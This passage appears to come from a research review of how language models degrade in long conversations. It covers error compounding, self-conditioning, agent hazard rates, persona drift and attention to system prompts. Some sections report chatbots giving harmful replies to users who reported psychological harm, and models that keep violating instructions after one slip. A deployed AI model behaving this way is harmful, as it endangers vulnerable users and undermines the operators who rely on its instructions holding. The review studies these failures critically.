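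The theorem guarantees a close copy of whoever produced the demonstrations, including their mistakes, but a developer usually wants something better. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert for whom a fraction $\eta$ of actions are random noise. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations a learner needs to match the expert without the noise over $H$ steps grows like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. With 1% noise, that multiplies the data requirement by 2.7 for 100 steps and by about 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

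Long demonstrations almost always contain noise. If each step independently has a 1% chance of noise, 37% of 100-step demonstrations are clean, but only 0.004% of 1,000-step ones are. If one mistake makes the rest of a demonstration useless, hardly any of the data shows a good long run.

In one experiment, small transformers were trained to add 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. Cloning learned faster than the other methods when the expert's demonstrations were uncorrupted. The researchers then gave each of the expert's tokens a 20% chance of being corrupted, and corrupted every token after the first bad one. Cloning learned nothing from these demonstrations, even after more than a million of them.

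Mistakes usually do less damage in ordinary text than in the experiment, because someone who makes a typo still finishes the sentence sensibly. The experiment is more like a worked solution in which one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. Exponential growth is therefore a poor default assumption for conversation, but demonstrations with uncorrected mistakes could make long tasks much harder to learn than short ones.

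### Testing the assumptions on a real assistant

Realisability is unlikely to hold for a commercial assistant. Pre-training text comes from people who knew things that the text doesn't mention, and a finite network can't reproduce all their choices exactly. Fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model has the same problem. The assumption is most reasonable when teacher and student share an architecture. When it fails, the results of Rohatgi and colleagues allow loss to depend more strongly on length, but how strongly depends on $\varepsilon^2$, which is unknown for real assistants.

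Training also has to come close to the lowest possible log loss. Foster and colleagues show that a small shortfall doesn't add a factor of $H$ to their bound, but they measure the shortfall over a complete run, whereas developers normally track loss per token. If training falls short by the same amount $g$ on every token, the shortfall over a run is $gH$. When every step gets a score, the bound on total loss is of order $gH^2$, which is quadratic again. The sloppy model has a $g$ of only 0.0009, so a training curve can look excellent even when long replies usually contain a mistake.

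The theorem also assumes that demonstrations are as long as the conversations in which people will use the model. If all the training conversations end by turn 10, two models that behave identically for 10 turns and differently afterwards have the same training loss, so the data can't determine which one training will produce. A model may still behave well at turn 50, since it uses the same parameters at every position and may apply what it learned earlier. But this depends on how neural networks generalise, and none of the theorems here guarantees it.

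This gap could matter for 50-turn instruction tests and very long coding sessions. It is a poor explanation for the losses in sharded conversations, because those losses appear within two or three turns and fine-tuning data almost certainly include conversations of that length.

The theorem allows for users who reply unpredictably. It treats the user as part of the environment, and the probability of the next message can depend in any way on the conversation so far. Users may even react to the assistant's mistakes in ways that no demonstration shows, because the proof already assumes that a run with any disagreement between the assistant and the demonstrator can lose the maximum reward.

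The theorem requires users to respond by the same rule in training and in use. Training conversations may come from paid writers or simulated users, who are unlikely to behave as Allan Brooks did during his month of delusional conversations with ChatGPT. A user like that can make the context unfamiliar before the assistant has departed from the expert. None of the bounds limits how much reward the model then loses.

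The theory applies even less to an assistant trained with reinforcement learning. The inequality with $4R$ holds however the model was trained, but the guarantee of a small distance applies only to a model that minimises log loss on the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning moves the model away from that minimum to obtain higher scores. If this makes the assistant better at maths than the people who wrote the demonstrations, a greater distance from them is an improvement.

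Training with rewards could also change how the assistant behaves after a mistake. Rewarding correct final answers may teach it to notice and repair its own errors, which would slow the growth of loss over a long conversation. Rewarding each reply separately could speed up that growth by encouraging confident early answers that cause problems several turns later. We can't predict which effect is larger from either the quadratic or the linear bound, because both describe a learner that only imitates.

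## Do a model's own earlier replies cause its later failures?

A model's earlier replies cause some of its later failures, but in sharded conversations their average effect is much smaller than the total drop in performance. Errors can compound only if a model's own output makes its later output worse. Researchers test this separately from the effect of context length by editing the assistant's earlier replies, leaving the user's messages unchanged, and checking whether the next reply improves.

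### Replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged"

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* reported losses of .137 to .224 out of 1 on the sharded tasks. Li and colleagues also tested how much the assistant's own replies contributed to these losses. They took the finished conversations of all five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B), replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again.

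Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from .550 to .577, a gain of .027 (95% confidence interval .013 to .041). The effect varied by task and model. Scores for calling software tools rose by .223, but scores for writing Python fell by .133, perhaps because the earlier replies contained a draft program that the model could have extended. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by .149, while the other four models' scores rose.

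On the four tasks where answers are either right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of these reversals are probably random, since models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero. The comparison doesn't include a rerun with the history unchanged, which would help show how many. Random changes should mostly cancel out in the average gain, though.

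The gain must come from removing the content of the replies, not from shortening the context. In 264 of the conversations, the researchers also tested replacements that repeated "Acknowledged" until they were as long as the original replies. The gain was .068 with these long replacements and .069 with the short ones. Both figures are higher than the average for all conversations, but the confidence intervals overlap.

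### How much of the decline do the replies explain?

The average gap between complete and sharded instructions was .186, so a gain of .027 recovers about 15% of it. This share depends heavily on DeepSeek V3.2. Without it, the average gain would be about .071 and the average gap .180, so the share would be about 40%.

Both percentages are net effects, because the replacement removes useful replies along with harmful ones. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, the replacement raised the success rate by 5.6 percentage points. Removing replies only where that helped would have raised the success rate by 15.7 points. This second figure is an upper bound, because choosing the better of two attempts raises the success rate even when the replacement has no effect. The harmful replies therefore probably account for more than 15% of the decline, but we can't tell from this experiment how much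 more.

Another problem is that the user's messages come from the original conversation, where the simulated user was responding to the assistant's original replies. If the assistant had asked how fast the boy makes snowballs, an answer like "about twenty an hour" is harder to interpret once the question is gone. The method also doesn't measure any harm the original replies did by influencing what the user said next.

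Also, the experiment measures only the benefit of replacing the model's replies with "Acknowledged". An expert would have noted the facts so far and asked for the missing ones, which might have helped more.

### Editing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues tested which replies caused the failures in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than with the complete instruction. They replaced one reply at a time and had the model rewrite all its later replies to the same user messages. In 151 of the conversations (63.7%), at least one edit raised the final score, and in 100 of those, several edits did. In the average conversation, 31.5% of the edits raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it.

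The 63.7% probably overstates how often a single reply caused the failure. Each conversation had about six replies to edit, and so about six chances to improve. All the conversations had also gone badly the first time, so some would have gone better on a second attempt without any edit. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects twice more, only 43 had the same effect (help, harm or no change) in all three runs.

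An edit's effect had almost no correlation with its distance from the final message (−.005). If models mainly copied their latest reply, edits near the end of the conversation would have helped most. Edits did more good earlier in a conversation, as compounding would predict because an early error has longer to do harm, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −.139 with relative position). In Qwen3-14B, helpful edits changed the model's later internal states more than edits that made no difference, although no internal measure tested worked across all tasks.

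A single wrong assumption can do lasting harm without causing any further mistakes. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight no earlier than 6 p.m. and an assistant that records the opposite. Even if the assistant interprets everything else correctly, it will keep proposing the wrong flights because it has already ruled out the right one. The paper's method estimates which interpretation was wrong, then checks it with the user or drops it. After a failed proposal, this led to the right answer in 46–79% fewer extra turns than the best alternative.

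### Real conversations

Users often change the subject in real conversations, so a model's earlier replies may matter less there. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reran 350 real conversations of five to ten turns with GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models. GPT-5 compared the new replies, and a human checker agreed with its judgments of quality in 74 of 80 cases.

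Three of the four models answered about as well with a one-sentence summary in place of each earlier reply, or with only the latest exchange, as they did with the full conversation. Removing all the assistant's replies but keeping the user's messages usually lowered quality somewhat. So the replies contained something useful, but the models needed little of their text. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' later messages were new requests that made sense on their own.

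The main comparison used the earlier replies recorded in the datasets, which other models had written. When these were replaced with each model's own replies, GPT-5.2 still did better with the replies than without them, but GPT-OSS-20B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did better without them. On sharded maths problems, removing the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy, in line with the gains Li and colleagues found.

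Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors and habits that a model carries over from its earlier replies. In one conversation, a user asked for code that grouped data with UMAP, then asked for t-SNE instead. The model kept a setting from the first program, which caused a bug in the second. Another model, used as a judge, flagged pollution in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies and in 39.3% of conversations.

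When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge no longer found pollution in any of the 96 cases they retested. This rules out length as the cause. But the result is partly true by definition, because a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its context. The result also doesn't show whether the new replies were better. In one new reply, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as though it had written it.

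### Do errors lead to more errors?

The most direct evidence that a model's earlier replies cause its later failures comes from a running-total task by Sinha and colleagues. They gave models an invented history in which a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong, and measured turn accuracy, the share of new additions that were right. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell.

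Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the share of errors in that history rose. For these models, the experiment confirms the imitation learning account's prediction that replacing the model's history with an expert's removes nearly all of the decline.

The researchers call the effect self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models are better at predicting how a text continues, so this would also explain why they are no less susceptible, which covariate shift would not.

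Something similar happens in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three tests of AI agents and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. One agent, for example, kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. They caution that it is hard to judge objectively which steps were wrong in these tasks. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small agents that repeat a tool call immediately after it fails, and points out that clearing the failed attempt from the context also discards the information about what went wrong.

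### What reasoning changes

Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. At turn 100, they were as accurate when every earlier total in the history was wrong as when the history was correct. Their reasoning did not refer to the earlier totals, so they presumably added up the numbers again from the start. Telling models to check their previous answers worked less well. It helped Gemma models in early turns, but the checks filled the context window, and the Qwen3 models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

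Reasoning helps less when the model has to engage with the mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these and asked for a new solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over 16 attempts at each of 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

| Model | No wrong solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
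|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The strongest models lost only a few points here and none in some other competitions. The open models generally lost much more, and telling them that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle where researchers can compare the structure of two solutions, the new attempts still resembled the wrong solution.

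The wrong solutions in the table came from a fixed set of open models, so most of these results concern other models' errors. But GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy also fell from round to round when it repeatedly revised its own answers, while a majority vote among independent attempts raised its accuracy. Reasoning therefore doesn't protect every model from errors in its context, even though it solved the problem in the running-total task.

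### Correcting one's own mistakes

Models are worse at correcting an error when it appears in their own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's unfinished reply. If $p_{\text{user}}$ and $p_{\text{own}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model still reached the right answer, the blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{user}}}.$$

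The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models, meaning they recovered from errors in their own replies about a third as often as from errors elsewhere. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't. Tsui attributes this to their training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the median example contains no correction markers such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. This supports the covariate shift explanation.

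However, planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui attributed models' own errors to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Many real errors may go uncorrected because the model can't detect them, whoever made them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) also found that training on artificial errors transferred poorly to a model's own errors. Even when the models detected a mistake, they often repeated it.

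### The older debate about exposure bias

Researchers were arguing about this before chat assistants existed. They used the term exposure bias for the mismatch between training a model on real text and having it continue its own output. Many proposed new training methods to remove it, but He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* whether it did much harm.

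Researchers trained a language model on Wikipedia and had it continue either real text or text it had written itself. Starting from its own text lowered the usual quality scores by about 1% at most, and the difference did not grow as that text lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Paid raters' quality scores for the two kinds of continuation differed by only 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 5. Even when the researchers shuffled the words of the preceding text, the model's writing became more normal as it went on, which they called self-recovery.

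Arora and colleagues later reported near-quadratic growth in GPT-2's total loss. Part of the disagreement comes from the sampling method. When GPT-2 always took the most probable token, it got stuck repeating a sentence about a blockade, and the excess loss from accumulation was 61%. The excess was 39% with ordinary random sampling, which He and colleagues also used, and 25% with slightly more randomness. The GPT-2 passages were also much longer.

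We can't learn much about accuracy from either experiment. A model can continue a Wikipedia article fluently after almost any beginning, but if a running total is already wrong, adding the next number correctly still gives a wrong total. The self-recovery that He and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that models keep writing fluently after an odd sentence, but weak evidence that they recover from factual or logical errors.

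### Linear or quadratic growth?

Under self-conditioning, how fast the total number of errors grows depends on whether a model responds to the number of its earlier replies that were wrong or to the share. Suppose the chance of an error is $\varepsilon = 1\%$ after a clean history and rises by $\beta = 0.5$ times the share of earlier replies that were wrong. The error rate then levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-\beta) = 2\%$, so the total grows linearly rather than quadratically.

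Now suppose instead that each earlier error permanently adds $\gamma = 1$ percentage point to the chance of another. The expected number of errors after $T$ turns is

$$N_T = \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}\left[(1+\gamma)^T - 1\right] \approx \varepsilon T + \frac{\varepsilon\gamma T^2}{2},$$

where the approximation holds while $\gamma T$ is small. After 100 turns, the two assumptions give almost the same total, 1.9 errors if the share matters and 1.7 if the number does. After 200 turns, they give 3.8 and 6.3. Comparing different histories at turn 100 can't distinguish between them, because a larger share of wrong replies is also a larger number.

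The growth of total loss also depends on whether the model can undo an error, and the evidence on this is clearer. Removing the assistant's replies made about half of the failed sharded conversations succeed, so the user's messages often still contained everything the model needed. A reasoning model that goes back to those messages can recover at the next turn, as the Qwen3 models did, and its total loss should grow roughly linearly.

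Models that answer immediately recover much less reliably, so early quadratic growth is plausible for them when later answers build on earlier ones. Even a reasoning model may be unable to recover if its own reply is the only remaining record of a fact. This could happen after compaction, when a summary containing the mistake has replaced the user's original message.

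## Does drift speed up, level off or come suddenly?

Most measured drift either appears within the first few turns and then levels off, or grows slowly over dozens of turns. There is little evidence that it speeds up. Sudden failures are harder to rule out, because researchers usually publish averages over many conversations, and an average can fall smoothly even if each conversation fails all at once.

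### What each theory predicts

| Assumption | Share of conversations off track at each turn | What happens in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are random and permanent | Climbs, then flattens near 100% | One switch from good to bad |
| Errors are random, but the model recovers | Climbs briefly, then stays constant at a lower level | Short bad spells |
| Something pulls the model back towards normal | Levels off | Small deviations around a steady level |
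| The model tips when the context crosses a threshold | Jumps, if all conversations cross it at the same turn | One switch, at a predictable turn |

The quadratic bound comes from the worst case, in which errors are permanent. But a drift curve that levels off is compatible with every assumption in the table, so researchers also need to know the level at which it flattens and how drift develops in individual conversations.

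### How averages hide sudden failures

Suppose ten conversations each score 100 until they fail, and 0 from then on. If one more conversation fails at each turn, the average falls from 100 to 90, then 80, then 70. The average falls the same way if all ten conversations instead lose 10 points per turn. After five turns, though, the sudden failures have left five conversations at 100 and five at 0, while the gradual decline has left all ten at 50.

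Regular reminders are a suitable way to prevent a gradual decline, but a sudden and permanent failure calls for a way to detect the switch and return the conversation to the last good reply.

One solution is to record when each run first fails. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this approach for agents in episodes of up to 20 steps, where an agent ends its episode by making a claim. The paper models the hazard $h_i(t)$, which is the chance that agent $i$ makes its claim at step $t$ if it hasn't done so before:

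$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i^{\top}\beta.$$

Here $X_i$ describes the model and the experimental conditions, $\beta$ contains their effects, and $\alpha_t$ is a separate baseline for each step. The hazard can therefore rise, fall or jump without the researchers choosing its shape in advance. But it can be misleading when some runs are harder than others, a problem that has come up in a debate about agent tasks.

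### Do agents have a half-life?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by the time a human needs for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those human-minutes. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$, the half-life, is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. This is the same curve as LeCun's formula for long outputs, with human-minutes in place of tokens, but Ord estimated the rate from data instead of assuming it.

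If the hazard is constant, an agent should reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, because $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, reached 80% success on 15-minute tasks and 50% on 59-minute tasks, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data, and took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

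In 2026, other analyses fitted the more flexible Weibull curve, $S(t) = \exp[-(t/s)^\kappa]$. Its hazard is constant if $\kappa = 1$ and falls during a task if $\kappa < 1$. One analysis estimated $\kappa$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, and Ord now concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. (A $\kappa$ of about 0.8 would also produce Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25.) That would be encouraging, because an agent that got through the first hour without failing would be less likely to fail in the second.

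Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 20%. The average hazard falls from 10.5% in the first minute to 3.0% in the eleventh and 1.3% in the twenty-first, even though the risk on each task stays the same, because the agent has already failed at most of the hard tasks by then. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted $\kappa$ was 0.53. Ord had pointed out the same possibility in a footnote in 2025.

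Running each task more than once can help separate the two explanations. In the example, an agent succeeds at 51% of 10-minute tasks, and two attempts at the same task both succeed 41% of the time, which is also the success rate for a single 20-minute task. The rate for two short runs matches the rate for one long run whenever the hazard is constant within each task, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the hazard rises during a task, the chance that two short runs both succeed is higher than the chance that one run of twice the length succeeds, and if the hazard falls, it is lower.

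Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with a clearly falling hazard. In one release, results for all five frontier models pointed to a rising hazard. In another, the result depended on how the human times were obtained. The test assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task. Zhao also acknowledges that the result could arise because human time measures difficulty only loosely.

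So METR's data don't show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. A rising hazard would fit compounding error, since small mistakes could accumulate before one ruins the task, but it would fit a decline caused by length equally well.

### A plateau over eight turns

The most direct claim that drift levels off comes from Dongre and colleagues. At each turn, they gave the tested model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation so far and compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the next tokens. GPT-4.1 served as the reference for behaviour that keeps to the original goal. Their measure of drift is the KL divergence

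$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the tested model's distribution and $p_t$ is GPT-4.1's. They describe its change from turn to turn as

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

where $g_t$ is any systematic change, $\eta_t$ is noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. If $g_t$ tends to raise a low divergence and lower a high one, the divergence settles around an equilibrium $D^*$. To estimate this equilibrium, they fitted the line $D_{t+1}-D_t = a + bD_t$, which crosses zero at $D^* = -a/b$.

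In one of the two tasks, a model rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points on each of eight turns, while the user pushed increasingly for a casual style. The table gives the fitted slopes and equilibria for this task.

| Model | Slope $b$, no reminders | Equilibrium, no reminders | Slope $b$, reminders | Equilibrium, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
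| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force, but independent noise would also produce a slope near −1. If divergence varies randomly around a fixed average, a lower value will usually follow an unusually high one, and the expected change is the average minus $D_t$. The fitted line would then explain half the variance in the changes. Without reminders, it explained 49% for both GPT-4.1 and the 70B model.

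The experiment therefore shows that divergence didn't accumulate, which counts against compounding in this task, but it doesn't show that anything pulled the models back. The slope of −2.44 implies that each deviation leads to an opposite one 1.44 times as large, so the equilibrium would be unstable. Eight turns give only seven changes to fit, so such odd values aren't surprising.

The measure can also miss drift. Both models receive the same history, so if that history causes the same errors in both, the divergence stays low. In the rewriting task, the user asks for a more casual style, so some of the divergence may come from the models following different instructions.

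In the other task, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6 to 12% in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B. A judge model rated how well the replies matched the customer's goal and profile, and its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. Drift sometimes resumed after the reminders, however, and in the rewriting task the 70B model's estimated equilibrium divergence was slightly higher with reminders than without them.

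Conversations of eight to ten turns are too short to show whether drift levels off or keeps growing slowly. If a model has a 1% chance per turn of going off track, 7.7% of conversations are off track at turn 8 if it never recovers, and 5.5% if it has a 10% chance of recovering at each turn. The gap becomes large only in much longer conversations. The experiment gives reason to doubt that drift grows very rapidly within the first few turns, but it doesn't show what happens at turn 50.

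### Where conversations between models end up

Ko and Geiping ran longer conversations to see whether models settle into characteristic states. In each conversation, two copies of the same model debated one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one arguing for and the other against. They converted each reply to an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic. Conversations by different models started close together and moved apart, and each model tended to end in its own region of the embedding space. The conversations ended in similar regions when they repeated selected debates with different random seeds, and also when they removed the assigned sides.

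The regions correspond to recognisable habits, which a judge model scored from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreement, although one of the two copies had instructions to oppose the topic. Grok 4.1 scored 0.12 for agreement and was the most adversarial.

Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, but their main statistic doesn't establish that they are separate. For each model, they divide the average squared distance between its end points and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own end points. They treat a score above 1 as evidence of separation. But the average squared distance between two sets is

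$$d^2(A,B) = W_A + W_B + \lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2,$$

where $W$ is the spread of a set and $\mu$ is its centre. Dividing by $W_A$ always gives at least 1, and two models with identical centres and equal spreads would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Their typical end point was further from its own centre than that centre was from another model's.

The average end points may still differ reliably, as the repeated runs suggest. But an attractor should also draw in conversations that start elsewhere, and this wasn't tested because all debates on a topic opened with the same neutral statement.

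An earlier report by Anthropic, which Ko and Geiping cite, describes a more extreme state. In at least 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If so, drift would build up and then level off when the models reached the end state.

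These frequencies don't apply directly to chats with people, because the partner influences where a conversation goes. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, their end points were on average 24% closer together than when each model talked to itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. A user who doesn't mirror the model could keep it from reaching its usual state, and an unusual user could lead it to a different one.

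### A formula for tipping points

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) proposes a formula for predicting when a model will switch from acceptable to unacceptable output. Johnson and Huo are physicists at George Washington University, and their work also appeared in the journal *Patterns*, according to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026).

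To apply the formula, a researcher collects examples of good and bad answers, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat", and the model turns each one into vectors. $B$ is the average vector for the good answers, $D$ for the bad answers, and $C$ for the conversation so far. The dot product of two vectors is larger when they point in similar directions, so if $C\cdot D > C\cdot B$, the formula predicts a bad answer immediately.

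Otherwise, the model starts well. If $B\cdot B > B\cdot D$, good sentences reinforce themselves and it never tips. But if $B\cdot D > B\cdot B$, each good sentence brings it closer to a bad one, and it tips after about

$$n^* = \frac{C\cdot(D-B)}{B\cdot(B-D)}\; e^{B\cdot(C-B)}$$

sentences. We can derive this by treating the model as a single attention step, which weights each earlier part of the text by the exponential of a dot product. After $n$ good sentences, the combined vector is proportional to $e^{B\cdot C}C + n\,e^{B\cdot B}B$. The model tips when this vector is equally aligned with $B$ and $D$, and solving for $n$ gives the formula. For example, if $C\cdot B = B\cdot B = 1$, $C\cdot D = 0.5$ and $B\cdot D = 1.1$, the conversation begins 0.5 on the good side and each sentence moves it 0.1 towards the bad side. It therefore tips after five sentences.

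Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven models with three loaded questions, such as "Are vaccines dangerous?" It correctly predicted whether the bad output would come immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases. They compare this with the 50% expected from random guessing, which is too easy a standard if most models produce the bad output immediately.

The forecast also uses the first token of the model's answer, so it isn't made entirely in advance. The test only distinguishes immediate from delayed tipping, so it doesn't check whether $n^*$ gives the right number of sentences. The models were versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT with at most 12 billion parameters, not modern assistants trained to refuse or correct themselves.

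Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. The odds of a bad reply were higher when bad content made up a larger share of the conversation so far (odds ratio 4.7). Conversation length made almost no difference (odds ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.17). They argue that this rules out explanations based on length.

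This doesn't rule out an indirect effect of length. If longer conversations accumulate bad content and that content leads to more of it, controlling for bad content removes much of the effect researchers would want to measure. The odds ratio of 4.7 has the same problem as the agent data. Some conversations may be bad throughout because of their subject or the user, so earlier bad replies would predict later ones without causing them. The analysis used category labels for people's messages and the chatbot's replies, so it didn't test the vector formula itself.

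The same data are also hard to square with a permanent switch to bad behaviour. Within conversations, the correlation between one reply being bad and the next being bad was only 0.09. Shuffling the replies gave −0.07, so bad replies do cluster. But if a long conversation switched once and stayed bad, the correlation would be close to 1. Labelling errors may have lowered the measured correlation, but the chatbots probably moved in and out of bad behaviour many times.

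### Which shape fits each kind of drift?

In sharded conversations, most of the loss in accuracy appears by the second or third turn, which fits an early drop better than a steady decline. We would expect this if the model makes a wrong assumption early and often keeps it. In the running-total task, where every answer builds on the last, models that don't reason before answering keep losing accuracy for much longer.

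On average, instruction-following declines smoothly over as many as 50 turns, then recovers when the user gives a new instruction. In individual conversations, though, the model may well fail suddenly. In Robinette and colleagues' experiment, one planted violation was often followed by more violations in long conversations, which suggests that a model can obey an instruction for many turns, break it once and then keep breaking it.

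An assigned persona fades gradually towards the default over 100 turns. This resembles a pull towards the model's usual behaviour, which here causes the drift instead of limiting it. In the long coding sessions of *ContextEcho*, by contrast, the default persona had already changed by the first measurement, so an early shift followed by a plateau fits better than errors that keep accumulating.

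## What changes inside the model when the persona slips?

When an assistant's default persona slips, the model's internal state moves away from a region that researchers can locate and measure. In tests on three open models, the user's latest message predicted more than half of the variation in the model's position. An assigned persona may instead fade because the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as more text follows it. Both changes can happen without the assistant making a mistake, so they are alternatives to compounding error as explanations for drift.

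### Attention to the system prompt

A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which it updates in dozens of successive layers. Researchers call these numbers activations. Attention is the step within a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If the system prompt has $n$ tokens and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the model processes token $t$, the prompt's share is

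$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,i}.$$

Kenneth Li and colleagues found drift within eight rounds of conversation and proposed attention decay as the cause. A head that spread its attention evenly would give a 100-token system prompt 10% of its attention after 1,000 tokens of context and 1% after 10,000. In the LLaMA2-7B head whose results they plot, the system prompt's share didn't decline steadily. It stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, then fell sharply by the next turn.

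They attribute these drops to the user's messages. In a simplified model, they prove that if the system prompt's activations lie within a narrow cone of directions, the text the model generates next stays close to that cone. Users can write about anything, and their words widen the cone, so the system prompt accounts for less of it. Unlike compounding error, this explanation doesn't require the assistant to make mistakes.

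The proof omits large parts of a real transformer and concerns the range of directions rather than the attention weights. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements show only that attention decay and drift happen together. They measured attention in a model with a tenth as many parameters as the LLaMA model in their main drift experiment.

### Does more attention restore the instruction?

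Changing the attention weights directly is a better test. Kenneth Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1 and smaller values mean a stronger intervention. It rescales every weight:

$$\alpha'_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the system prompt,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

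The attention weights still add up to 1. With $k = 0.5$, split-softmax raises the system prompt's share from 4% to 20%, or from 36% to 60%. It slows the decline in that share but doesn't guarantee a minimum, although *Prompting Against Persona Drift* says it does. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, the share would fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ instead of $1/t$.

Forcing a model to attend to one part of its context can make it worse at other tasks, so the researchers compared methods at equal drops in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In LLaMA2-chat-70B, split-softmax kept the chatbot at least as close to its instructions as repeating the system prompt did, without taking up extra context. However, split-softmax worked better than repetition in early turns and worse in later ones. This fits poorly with the theory, because a remedy for attention decay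 should help most once attention has decayed.

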